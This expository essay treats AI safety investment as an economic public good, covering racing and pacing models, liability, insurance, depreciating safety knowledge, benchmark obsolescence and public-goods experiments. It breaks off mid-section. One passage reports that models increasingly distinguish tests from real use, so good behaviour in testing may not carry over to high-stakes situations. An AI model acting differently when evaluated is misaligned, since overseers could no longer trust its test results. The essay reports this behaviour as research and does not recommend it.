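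If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past this point in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

If news that one firm has stopped takes long enough to reach the other, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, though equilibria in which both firms stop remain. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with a discount rate of 10 percent per period, racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 periods.

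With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of that example, but each would rather stop second, because the second to stop keeps advancing until the news arrives and gains a permanent lead. Each therefore holds out for a while after both would gain by stopping together. Faster news reduces this lead and shortens the wait.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival is irrational and will never stop. With an average delay of two periods, their formulas give these results for the same example:

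- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria for rational firms.
- Above 17 percent, a firm may be willing to stop first. At even odds, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent.

Better monitoring can make matters worse when trust is low, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. When each firm gives its rival about an 8 percent chance of being rational, both can stop at once if news of a stop takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, waiting is the better choice and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. A firm is willing to stop first only if the news arrives even faster.

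The model leaves out differences in belief, but a firm that sincerely believed the risk was low would probably behave much like the irrational rival. Suppose the hazard grows by about half each period and profits grow exponentially. A firm that estimated the hazard at a twentieth of its rival's figure would want to stop 7.5 periods later. The more worried firm would have no reason to stop earlier, because it would lose market share and the hazard would continue anyway. By this reasoning, the less worried firm sets the stopping point for both.

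Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that persists after development stops. A firm then compares its gain from scaling with λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the growth of the hazard, *r* is the discount rate, and λ is the current hazard. A higher background hazard makes stopping less attractive, because the firm has less of a future to protect. If worried firms believe that much of the danger is already here, they might race harder than unworried ones.

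### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development to let safety research catch up. In their model, firms can slow down, pause and start again. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive even during a pause, because the existing systems remain dangerous.

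In one pattern of behaviour, the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the other, the pacing profile, two firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader either waits for it immediately or races further ahead of safety before waiting. When the technology is too far ahead of safety, the leader doesn't wait, because it would lose growth during a long pause while remaining exposed to disaster.

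Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give endless racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The example below uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium profiles |
|---|---|---|
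| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

Racing instead of pacing moves a firm's technology forward by an extra 1 − *g* per unit of time. When both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and they prefer to race together if the hazard is lower than that. A firm whose rival is racing would give up the larger amount (1 − *g*)α by slowing down.

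In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 per unit of its current profits by racing, compared with 0.3396 by slowing until the rival caught up. Pacing can survive here if each firm expects the other to race forever once either departs from it.

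Hidden progress weakens that threat. If a firm's new models become visible only when it deploys them, it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. Pacing then fails at low hazards and survives at high ones, whatever the delay. In the middle region, it can last only if the delay is short enough. With the example's values and a discount rate of 3, raising a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.8 roughly quadruples the longest tolerable delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could reveal progress before deployment.

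These firms also agree on the risk. If they disagreed, each would presumably apply the cutoffs to its own estimate. In the example, a firm that put the effective hazard at 0.3 would abandon pacing even if its rival put it at 0.9, because by its own estimate racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The threat of a race would not deter this firm, because it would rather race.

But the worried firm may also be able to influence it by speeding up safety research. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and faster research raises *g* from 0.5 to 0.75. The cutoffs halve to 0.25 and 0.5, so pacing becomes acceptable to the firm whose belief is 0.3, even if that belief doesn't change. The model takes the speed of safety progress as given, so this too is an inference, but it suggests that research by worried firms could make restraint easier for everyone. Racing would still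 be an equilibrium at 0.3, so the firms would also have to coordinate on pacing.

### When to pay for the laggard's safety

Paying C to do more safety work may be the only way for A to get more safety under the weakest-link rule. Under summation, A gains nothing from paying C for work that A could do itself at the same cost.

Suppose A, B and C are all at a safety level of 10, and A offers to pay C to go up to 30. C would spend 20 more and get benefits it values at 11, so a payment of 9 would leave it no worse off. B already wants a level of 30 and would pay for its own increase. A would spend 29 in total, 20 on its own safety and 9 on the payment to C, and get an improvement it values at 66. If A spent the same 29 only on its own safety, the common level would stay at 10.

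The payment has to depend on what C does. In this example, extra wealth doesn't change how much safety C wants, so C would keep an unconditional gift and stay at 10. Help in kind, such as security staff or testing tools, would cost A more, because C would stop paying for the 10 it already supplies. A would then have to provide all 30 of C's safety and 20 more of its own, for a total of 50, which is still less than the 66 A would gain.

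In intermediate cases, A should compare how much safety a dollar buys at each firm. If A faces a single laggard that spends nothing, and the smaller effort counts in full while the larger counts half, a dollar spent on the laggard's safety buys twice as much as a dollar spent on A's own.

Payments also reward a developer for appearing unconcerned. If C secretly wanted a level of 30 too, it could claim to want only 10 and collect 9 for doing what it would have done anyway. Paying for restraint is likely to cost more than paying for security, because the payment has to replace the profits the developer expects from moving ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also implies that a firm can't be paid for slowing down if nobody can see how fast it is going.

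*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) gives some reason to think such arrangements can work without an outside enforcer. It finds self-enforcing institutions for weaker-link goods that leave some participants better off than separate decisions would, and none worse off. But it assumes identical countries, so it doesn't address cases where one party has to be persuaded that the good is worth having.

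Varian's remedy for weakest-link systems is a legal standard of care, under which a party that falls short must pay the other's losses if the system fails. This puts the cost on the careless party instead of the one that worries about failure. It works only if the careless party expects to pay. A developer that thinks failure is very unlikely may not expect to, and a catastrophe might leave no one able to collect.

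## Why would developers who see little risk pay for safety?

C pays nothing in the pure public-good model because its dollar would only slightly reduce the chance of a disaster that C considers very unlikely. But the same dollar might also make C's product more reliable and win C a customer. Economists call such a private benefit a joint product of the contribution. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) contrasts joint production with the accepted propositions about pure public goods, such as the claim that free-riding grows with group size.

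### Adding a private return

Suppose an actor that spends *g* on safety also gets a private benefit *r*(*g*) from its own spending. Its utility is now *x* + *v* ln *G* + *r*(*g*). Another dollar of safety brings it *v*/*G* through the public good and *r*′(*g*) privately, and it keeps spending until the two add up to the dollar's cost:

*v*/*G* + *r*′(*g*) = 1

An actor that sees no danger has a *v* of zero, so the condition reduces to *r*′(*g*) = 1. It spends on safety if the first dollar returns more than a dollar, and it keeps spending until an additional dollar would return no more than a dollar.

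In the example without wealth effects, suppose the first dollar brings each actor a private return of $2, and the return on each further dollar falls steadily to zero when spending reaches 24.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure public good | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| With the private return | 28 | 18 | 14 | 60 |
| With the private return, if C sees no danger | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |

B and C now pay more than half of the cost of safety. Only 2 of the 14 that C pays come from concern about the danger, so a company's safety budget is a poor measure of how worried the company is.

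The total is still 60. A's private return reaches zero once it has spent 24. Beyond that, A cares only about the total, so it cuts its own spending by whatever B and C add. In this case private returns spread the cost without making anyone safer. They raise the total only if A, too, earns a private return on its last dollar. If the return fell half as fast, reaching zero at 48, the total would be about 97.

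A private return also weakens the effect of group size, because C spends at least 12 however many others contribute. Cornes and Sandler (1994), in *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model*, found that an actor's best response can be to give more when others give more, even without income effects, which can't happen with a pure public good. Among AI companies, this might happen if one developer's testing led customers to expect the same from its rivals.

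### What a developer gets back

Customers provide the most direct return on safety spending. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a LessWrong post, describes a time when both Anthropic and OpenAI had models that users found untrustworthy. Neither company wanted this, and once one found a fix, the other would be under more pressure to find its own. Business customers probably add to the pressure, since a bank or hospital has more to lose from a wrong answer than someone planning a holiday. A reputation for care may also help a developer hire researchers who worry about safety.

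Liability gives a developer another reason to prevent harm, though a weak one if the developer thinks harm is very unlikely. A developer also can't pay more than it has. If a catastrophe did $2 trillion of damage and the developer had $100 billion, it could pay for at most 5 percent of the damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility.

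Insurance could lead a developer that sees little risk to act on its insurer's higher estimate. Suppose the developer puts the annual risk of a $10 billion claim at 1 percent and the insurer puts it at 5 percent. A safety measure that cuts the risk by a tenth reduces expected claims by $10 million a year by the developer's estimate and $50 million by the insurer's. If the insurer lowers the annual premium by $50 million in return, the developer has a reason to spend up to that amount each year on the measure, even if it still thinks the risk is 1 percent.

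The developer may not buy the policy, because the insurer's estimate of a fair premium is $500 million, for cover that the developer thinks is worth $100 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers are unlikely to make AI as safe as they could unless the law requires developers to buy cover. An insured developer also has less to lose from an accident, which insurers can counter with deductibles, premiums based on each client's risk, and refusals to cover careless clients. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

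Some private returns to safety work are public goods within the industry. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, because an AI accident would damage every developer's reputation. A company that prevents one therefore also protects its competitors. Safety work meant to persuade legislators that new rules are unnecessary benefits competitors too, since strict rules would bind careful and careless companies alike. Each company would therefore prefer that the others do this work.

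### Who pays in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that invest in safety purely for profit. One provider offers a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies use the model for customer service, and it might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agencies bear the resulting fines and loss of reputation, and the provider bears none of them directly.

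The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, the firms add training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the firm's own. The term *b* measures how much accidents cost when training is poor, and β how quickly more data reduces that cost. Since ρ is less than 1, the provider's general-purpose data helps less than data from the firm's own business.

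Each firm has a target level of safety, *k*ₘ, which is higher when accidents are costlier or the market is larger, and lower when data is more expensive. The firm adds just enough to reach the target:

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ)

Here again, the provider's training crowds out the firms' own. Until the provider reaches the target alone, its training saves the firms money but doesn't make their products safer. The provider has an advantage because one round of its training serves every firm. With enough firms, it may therefore invest past the target, and the firms then add nothing.

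Competition leads the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs takes business from its rivals. By Tsoy's formulas, with five firms, moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5) and β = 1, the target is 53 percent above the level that is best for the industry. It is 3 percent below the level that maximises market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from the products but leaves out direct harm to them from accidents. More competition doesn't always help, because adding firms lowers each firm's profits and therefore its target.

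The provider tends to invest too little because the firms keep part of the gain. If it charges a subscription, captures half of each firm's gain and has a ρ of 0.5, it invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are still adding training of their own. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more investment, but bargaining over fees separately doesn't produce it. In this range the firms make up the shortfall themselves, which wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe.

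Moving some of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges the firms for it. New liability makes preventing accidents more valuable but also makes the business less profitable, so it raises investment only if training can prevent enough of the accidents.

In this model, a provider that thinks the risk of catastrophe is zero invests as much in safety as one that thinks it is 20 percent, if both face the same market. But Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers toxic output, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, and it assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as training data grows.

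### Releasing now or testing first

A developer can also give up profit for safety by delaying a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a new AI technology that may be unsafe. A firm alone in the market earns a profit of 1 per period if its technology is safe. If the technology is unsafe, releasing it causes a disaster, and the firm pays a liability *L*, which may be less than the damage to society.

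Each firm can release immediately or spend the first period testing. Tests may miss a danger, but they never flag a safe technology as dangerous. If a firm releases first and its technology turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters, so even a firm that cares only about profit has to weigh that advantage against the liability.

Suppose both firms put the chance of danger at 40 percent, and their technologies are so similar that both are safe or neither is. Testing is perfect, the first to release keeps 90 percent of the market, and both periods count equally. The model then gives these results:

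- If *L* is between 1.5 and 2.1, both firms release without testing, although both would earn more by waiting.
- If *L* is between 2.1 and 2.7, they may both release or both wait, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If *L* is above 2.7, both wait.

If the firms instead put the chance of danger at 10 percent, *L* would have to exceed about 16 to ensure that both wait. A liability large enough to restrain worried firms may therefore have no effect on firms that see little risk.

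When tests are less reliable, firms may wait for a different reason. Each can learn from the other's release whether its own technology is safe. Suppose tests catch three quarters of unsafe technologies, the first firm to release keeps only 60 percent of the market, *L* is 2 and the chance of danger is 45 percent. If one firm releases and the other watches, the first can expect to lose 0.02 and the second to gain 0.22. Neither releases, although their combined profits would be higher if one did. Choi and colleagues call this free-riding on a rival's experiment. A developer that holds back may therefore look cautious when it is only waiting for a rival to take the risk.

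Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period, which rules out an irreversible catastrophe. Firms may also gain much more from speed when developing the most advanced systems. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value.

### Warm glow

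People may also give because they enjoy giving. James Andreoni called this satisfaction warm glow in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). In his model, a person's utility depends on their own contribution as well as on private consumption and the total supply of the good. Mathematically, warm glow works like the private return *r*(*g*), except that the benefit is a feeling instead of revenue.

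Warm glow weakens neutrality because contributions by others, or by the government with your taxes, don't feel the same as your own. Suppose A is the only contributor, and the government taxes it 20 and spends the money on safety. In the pure model, A cuts its giving from 60 to 40 and the total stays at 60. If A also gets a warm glow worth 15 ln *g*, it gives 75 before the tax and 60 after it. The total rises from 75 to 80 because A cuts its giving by only three quarters of the tax.

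Warm glow probably explains donors' behavior better than companies', though a founder who wants to be the sort of person who builds AI responsibly could feel it too. Someone who thinks AI safety is pointless is unlikely to get much satisfaction from paying for it. Warm glow also depends on how much a person gives, not on what the money achieves, so it may support popular safety projects as readily as effective ones.

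### What customers can see

Developers earn private returns on safety work that somebody notices. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and gives bad advice in one of every 10,000, or 100 a day. Customers will soon notice if its developer halves that rate. But if the developer halves its annual risk of causing a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises only from 90 to 95 percent, and customers will probably see the same clean record either way.

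Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Trout similarly expects market forces to do more to prevent accidents that hurt a company's own customers than catastrophes that hurt everyone else.

Traits that customers like can even make a product less safe. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models' rates of errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their benchmark scores hardly changed.

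The main reply is that product reliability and catastrophe prevention use many of the same methods, so a developer who sees little risk can help prevent catastrophe without intending to. The training that stops a chatbot from giving unqualified advice can also teach it to refuse to help with a cyberattack. Outside experts who search a model for weaknesses may find both embarrassing errors and dangerous abilities. Better tools for explaining a model's outputs would make products more reliable and catastrophes easier to prevent.

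This argument is convincing for misuse, where the dangerous request resembles many harmless ones that the developer already handles, but it is weaker for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in ordinary conversations and standard tests may not carry over to a rare situation with much higher stakes. Customers would have no reason to complain about such a model until it failed.

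A gains more from B and C's product safety when more of it also helps against catastrophe. If all of it helped, A would pay 28 of the 60 it wants, as in the table. If only a quarter helped, B and C would spend 13.5 and 12.5, but only 6.5 of that total would count against catastrophe, so A would have to supply the other 53.5.

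## What changes when safety knowledge builds up over time?

So far, A, B and C have invested in safety once and benefited from it immediately. But a method for detecting deception that a laboratory publishes this year may still work in ten years, though a test for dangerous abilities may be useless in two. Safety knowledge is a stock that grows when someone invests in it and loses value as AI systems change. The need to maintain this stock gives actors a new reason to hold back, because others can respond to one actor's contribution today by contributing less tomorrow.

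### A stock that needs upkeep

Let *S* be the stock of safety knowledge and *d* the rate at which it loses value. If the actors together invest *I* per year, the stock changes each year by

*I* − *dS*

Suppose each actor now gets a benefit of *v* ln *S* every year, with the same values of *v* as before (60, 30 and 10), and a unit of knowledge costs $1. Another unit brings A a benefit of 60/*S* in the first year. After that the benefit shrinks at rate *d* as the knowledge goes out of date, and A also discounts the future at rate *r*. The unit is therefore worth (60/*S*)/(*r* + *d*) to A in total. A invests until this equals $1, so it holds the stock at

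*S* = 60/(*r* + *d*)

The efficient stock is 100/(*r* + *d*), because the three actors' benefits add up to 100/*S*. With *r* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.15, A builds a stock of 300 and the efficient stock is 500. A must then spend 45 a year to keep the stock from shrinking. B and C would want stocks of only 150 and 50, so they pay nothing.

The table shows what happens at other rates of depreciation, with *r* still at 0.05.

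| Depreciation rate *d* | Stock A holds | Efficient stock | A's upkeep per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.15 | 300 | 500 | 45 |
| 0.45 | 120 | 200 | 54 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 100 | 57 |

When safety knowledge depreciates faster, A spends more each year to maintain a smaller stock. The depreciation rate doesn't change who pays, and A always provides 60 percent of the efficient amount. In the last row, the knowledge is worth so little after a year that the stocks match those in the one-off example.

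Durable knowledge also protects the group if A goes bankrupt or stops worrying about safety. At a depreciation rate of 0.15, the stock would take 4.6 years to fall from 300 to 150, the level at which B would start maintaining it. At 0.45, it would take only a year and a half to fall from 120 to B's preferred 60. With no depreciation, B and C could rely on the stock A left and never contribute.

### Why a contribution today lowers contributions tomorrow

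Suppose B adds a dollar's worth of knowledge to A's stock of 300. If A kept spending 45 a year, B would eventually get 50 cents of benefit from that dollar. But A only wants a stock of 300, so it stops spending until enough knowledge has gone out of date to bring the stock back to that level, which takes about eight days. B therefore gets only about a tenth of a cent of benefit.

B wasn't going to contribute, but the same reaction discourages actors who otherwise would. If two developers are equally worried, each knows that whatever it adds this year will let the other spend less next year. Fershtman and Nitzan (1991) showed in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* that free-riding gets worse when contributors can see the group's total and adjust their giving to it, because each can then free-ride on everyone's future contributions as well as their current ones. If the actors could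 commit to a schedule of contributions, this extra incentive to free-ride would disappear.

The result depends on which equilibrium the actors reach. *The Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012) cites later work showing that Fershtman and Nitzan had picked the equilibrium with the lowest welfare. In the paper's own model, where actors can also take contributions back, a group may end up with more or less of the good than one member would build alone.

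### Giving in instalments

Seeing what others have given can also help if actors base their next payment on it. Suppose two developers want a shared testing facility that costs $20. Every dollar either developer spends on it is worth 60 cents to each of them, and finishing the facility is worth an extra $1 to each.

If both developers have to pay their 10 at once, each gains 3 by paying its share but 6 by letting the other pay alone, so neither pays. They could instead pay in ten instalments of 1, with each stopping for good if the other misses a payment. A developer that skips the first instalment then gains 0.6 and loses the facility, while one that keeps paying gains 3. Even in the last round, a developer gains more by paying (1.2) than by skipping (0.6).

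The $1 for finishing is essential when there is a fixed last round. Without it, both actors would skip the last payment. Expecting this, they would also skip the one before, and so on back to the start.

*Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000) studies this kind of giving in a general model where players see only the group's total. It finds that patient players with similar preferences can complete a project, or nearly complete it, given enough time. The need for similar preferences is a serious limitation for AI safety. If one of the developers valued each dollar spent at 5 cents, it would be paying 10 for a facility worth only 2 to it, so the other's threat to stop would give it no reason to contribute.

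Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) tested the theory in the laboratory. People gave more when they could contribute over several rounds than when they could contribute only once. But the increase didn't depend on whether there was a bonus for finishing, or on whether players could respond to what the others had given. Instalments may therefore raise contributions, but apparently not because players fear that others will stop giving.

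### When contributions can't be taken back

A laboratory's contribution to safety may be permanent, such as a published method, or reversible at any time, such as a pause in development. *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) compares these two cases in an experiment with 129 students at Caltech and Columbia.

The students played in groups of three, where each player received 20 units per period, or groups of five, where each received 16. They could keep these units or invest them in a common stock *G*, which paid each player 4√*G* per period and did not depreciate. After each period, the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing, decided by a die roll. In half the sessions, players could also withdraw up to an equal share of the stock and keep it.

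In a group of three, another unit of stock earns each player 2/√*G* in the current period. What it is worth to the investor in the next period depends on the rules:

- If nobody can withdraw, the unit will still be there, so its future value is 0.75 (the chance that the game continues). Players invest until 2/√*G* + 0.75 = 1, which gives a stock of 64.
- If players can withdraw, the group will take the extra unit back out and the investor will get only a third of it. The condition becomes 2/√*G* + 0.25 = 1, and the stock is only 7.
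- The efficient stock counts all three players' benefits, so 6/√*G* + 0.75 = 1 and the stock is 576.

These equilibrium predictions assume that players respond only to the current stock. If they also rewarded and punished each other for past behaviour, the prediction could reverse. Groups that can withdraw could punish more severely, and those patient enough could reach the efficient stock.

The table compares the predictions after ten periods with the median stock the students had built by periods 9 to 11.

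| Players | Withdrawals allowed? | Equilibrium | Observed | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| 5 | Yes | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| 3 | No | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| 5 | No | 42 | 350 | 800 |

Groups that couldn't withdraw built far larger stocks than groups that could. The equilibrium predicts a difference in this direction, but the actual difference was much larger. Students in every version at first invested more than the equilibrium predicts. Those who could withdraw soon did, and about a third of all their decisions were withdrawals. In the other groups, the extra early investment stayed in the stock and students kept adding to it.

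The students also invested more after periods when their group had invested more, and this response was several times stronger when withdrawals were impossible. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from cooperation that the equilibrium doesn't account for. Everyone in a group valued the stock equally, so the experiment doesn't test whether the member who valued it most would have provided most of it.

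Depreciation weakens the protection, because actors who can't take anything out can still skip the upkeep, as A does for eight days. In *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2014) found that several long-run stocks are possible when the good depreciates, and that these converge to a single stock as depreciation approaches zero. Whatever the depreciation rate, the best of these stocks approaches the efficient one as actors become more patient.

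This is an argument for publishing AI safety research. A moderately worried developer can add a method to the shared body of knowledge, knowing that nobody can remove it. A developer that slows down instead has to trust its rivals not to speed up again next year.

### Knowledge that others make obsolete

A published method can stop working when developers build different kinds of systems. For example, a technique for reading a model's reasoning is of little use on a model that no longer reasons in words.

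This sort of obsolescence can be sudden. Suppose a new type of system makes the entire stock useless once every four years on average. This has the same effect on A's investment as adding 0.25 to the depreciation rate, so A would hold a stock of 133 instead of 300, and would have to rebuild it from nothing each time.

B and C may themselves cause the obsolescence. If their race to build better systems raises *d* from 0.15 to 0.45, A spends 54 a year instead of 45 and its stock falls from 300 to 120. C therefore raises A's costs without interfering with A's research, and the basic model includes no mechanism for making C pay for this.

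Secrecy causes a different kind of loss, because developers repeat each other's work. Suppose each developer keeps its findings private, and those findings protect only that developer. A would build a stock of 300, B 150 and C 50, with much of the work duplicated. Their combined effort would be 500, which is as much as the efficient shared stock requires, but A would have only 300 units of knowledge to use and C only 50. If A published its stock, C would have 300 without doing any work of its own, and might become less dangerous to the others.

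### Tests that models outgrow

Evaluations probably lose value faster than any other kind of safety knowledge. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the validity of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models, as a stock much like *S*:

next period's validity = (1 − δ) × this period's validity + renewal

The depreciation rate, δ, rises as the best models improve, because a question helps compare models only if some of them can answer it and others can't. Models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within eighteen months of its release.

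Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. Once every leading model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which models are safe to release, and they need a harder one.

Publishing a test's questions brings it closer to a pure public good, but also makes it depreciate faster, since developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions private and publishing everything else, including who wrote the test, how they checked it for leaks and when they will retire it. They also want test makers to be independent of the companies whose models they test, because a company that controls a test can choose questions that suit its own model.

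One of their propositions is that private test makers invest too little. If validity is worth *V* to society and a maker captures only a fraction α of that value, the maker stops investing when α times the marginal benefit to society equals the marginal cost. In the stock model, A's α is 0.6, so it holds 300 instead of 500. A testing company that captured a tenth of the benefit would hold 50.

The proposition follows almost directly from the assumption that α is less than one. This assumption is plausible for a test that regulators, customers and rivals all use, but Esposito and Zhang don't estimate α and list it as a question for future research. Without an estimate, we can't say how large the shortfall is.

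They also argue that replacements become more expensive, because harder questions need rarer experts. If the cost of a unit of knowledge doubled, A would still spend 45 a year in the stock model but hold only 150 units. A flat budget for evaluations could therefore hide a steady decline in how much they reveal.

### Does automated research reward waiting?

If AI systems can do more and more of the research on AI safety, each finding will cost less next year than it does now. A developer could then get more findings for the same money by waiting.

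Suppose the cost of safety knowledge falls by 30 percent a year. Anything A buys today loses value in one more way, because A could have bought it more cheaply later. The falling price works like additional depreciation, so A's stock at today's price is

60/(0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30) = 120

A would at first hold a stock of 120 instead of 300, then add to it as research became cheaper, reaching 300 after about three years. The efficient stock would also fall, from 500 to 200. Some delay would therefore be sensible even for a group that cooperated perfectly, so a developer that waits for cheaper research isn't necessarily free-riding.

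The calculation assumes that safety is equally valuable every year, but waiting is much riskier if the danger comes soon. If A began waiting at the start of the 18-month race in Gan's calibration, it would have a stock of only 188 by the end.

Some safety work may also become more expensive. If its cost rose by 10 percent a year, A should hold 600 now, twice as much as at constant cost. Writing hard test questions might be an example. Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals, who earned more per hour on this work than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

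The pay gap suggests that expert judgement is still scarce, which counts against relying on cheap automated evaluation. But it doesn't show that the price of that judgement is rising. Esposito and Zhang present the need for elite human evaluators as a fact about current testing, not a permanent limit on AI. AI systems may learn to write hard questions themselves, though people would still need some way to check tests that one AI had written for another.

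Uncertainty about the danger is another reason to wait, since a developer can't get its money back if the risk turns out to be small. Ferrari, Riedel and Steg (2018), in *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty*, note that uncertainty and irreversibility together usually make people reluctant to invest, but they found that the combination did not worsen free-riding in one case with identical actors. The actors in their model don't react when someone departs from the expected plan, so the model doesn't capture how A cut its upkeep when B contributed.

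Waiting also carries the risk that nobody will contribute when the time comes. *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game* (Bogatov, 2017) examines a game in which four players each receive 10 units per round for ten rounds. In every round, they vote on how much to invest in making the public good more productive, and then each privately decides how much to contribute to it. At the start, each contributed unit returns 0.3 units to every player. The group does best if everyone invests for three and a half rounds, which raises the return to 0.65, and then contributes everything. Each player then ends up with 169 units, compared with 100 if everyone had kept their units.

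But at a return of 0.65, a player still loses 0.35 on each unit it contributes. If all four keep their money after the investment phase, each finishes with 65, which is less than if they had never invested. Developers that put off safety research until AI can do it cheaply could end up in the same position, with excellent research tools but no developer willing to pay to use them for everyone's benefit.

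## What do people do in experiments when they value a public good differently?

The students in the experiment by Battaglini and colleagues all valued the common stock equally, but other economists have given players unequal reasons to contribute. Most used a simpler game, in which contributions don't carry over from one round to the next.

### The standard game

Four players each receive $10, decide at the same time how much to put in a group account, and keep the rest. The experimenter adds 60 cents to every dollar in the group account and divides the total equally, so each player gets 40 cents from each dollar, no matter who contributed it. Economists call these 40 cents the marginal per-capita return.

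If nobody gives anything, all four end with $10. If everyone gives everything, they each end with $16. But if three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth ends with $22 and the others with $12. Giving a dollar costs the giver a net 60 cents, whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

The return corresponds to what another dollar of safety was worth to A, B and C. That value fell as the total rose, so B could stop once A had paid. In the standard game, the return stays at 40 cents however much the group has given. The game can therefore test whether people give when it costs them money, but not whether one large contributor lets the others stop.

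People in experiments give more than the equilibrium predicts. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) recount in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* that inexperienced players contribute about half their money in the first round. They give less as the game goes on and more when the return is higher, even though they lose money by giving whenever they get back less than a dollar for each dollar they give.

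Experimenters can create unequal valuations by paying some players more than others from the group account, or by making the money players keep worth more to some than to others. The two methods are equivalent for a player who cares only about earnings, because 30 cents back on one dollar is the same rate of return as 60 cents back on two. But if only the value of kept money differs, all players benefit equally from the good and differ in what it costs them to provide it. Buckley and Croson (2006) studied unequal incomes, which tests the effect of wealth rather than valuation.

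### High-valuation players give more

Fisher, Isaac and colleagues (1995), in *Heterogenous demand for public goods*, varied the value of a kept token within ten groups of four. A token in the group account paid each member 0.6 cents. A kept token was worth 0.8 cents to two members and 2 cents to the other two, so giving a token returned 75 percent of its kept value to the first type and 30 percent to the second. After ten rounds the players swapped types and played ten more. All had played this kind of game before and knew that other people's tokens might be worth more or less than their own.

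The high-return players gave more on average in all 20 rounds. The gap was statistically significant in only one of the first ten rounds, but in all of the last ten. Everyone played both types, so the gap can't simply be due to more generous people getting the high return. The equilibrium model doesn't explain it either, since players of both types lost money by giving.

An older experiment, which Fisher and colleagues describe, was closer to the situation of A, B and C. In 1985, Isaac, McCue and Plott formed groups of five high demanders and five low demanders, and each extra unit of the good was worth less to a player than the one before. The high demanders gave more than the low demanders, but they didn't give a larger share of what they would have paid at their Lindahl prices. If A, B and C behaved like this and each gave half of their Lindahl payment, they would give 30, 15 and 5, whereas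 the equilibrium is 60, 0 and 0. The players didn't know each other's valuations, so the low demanders may not have realised how much they could leave to others.

### Low-valuation players give little

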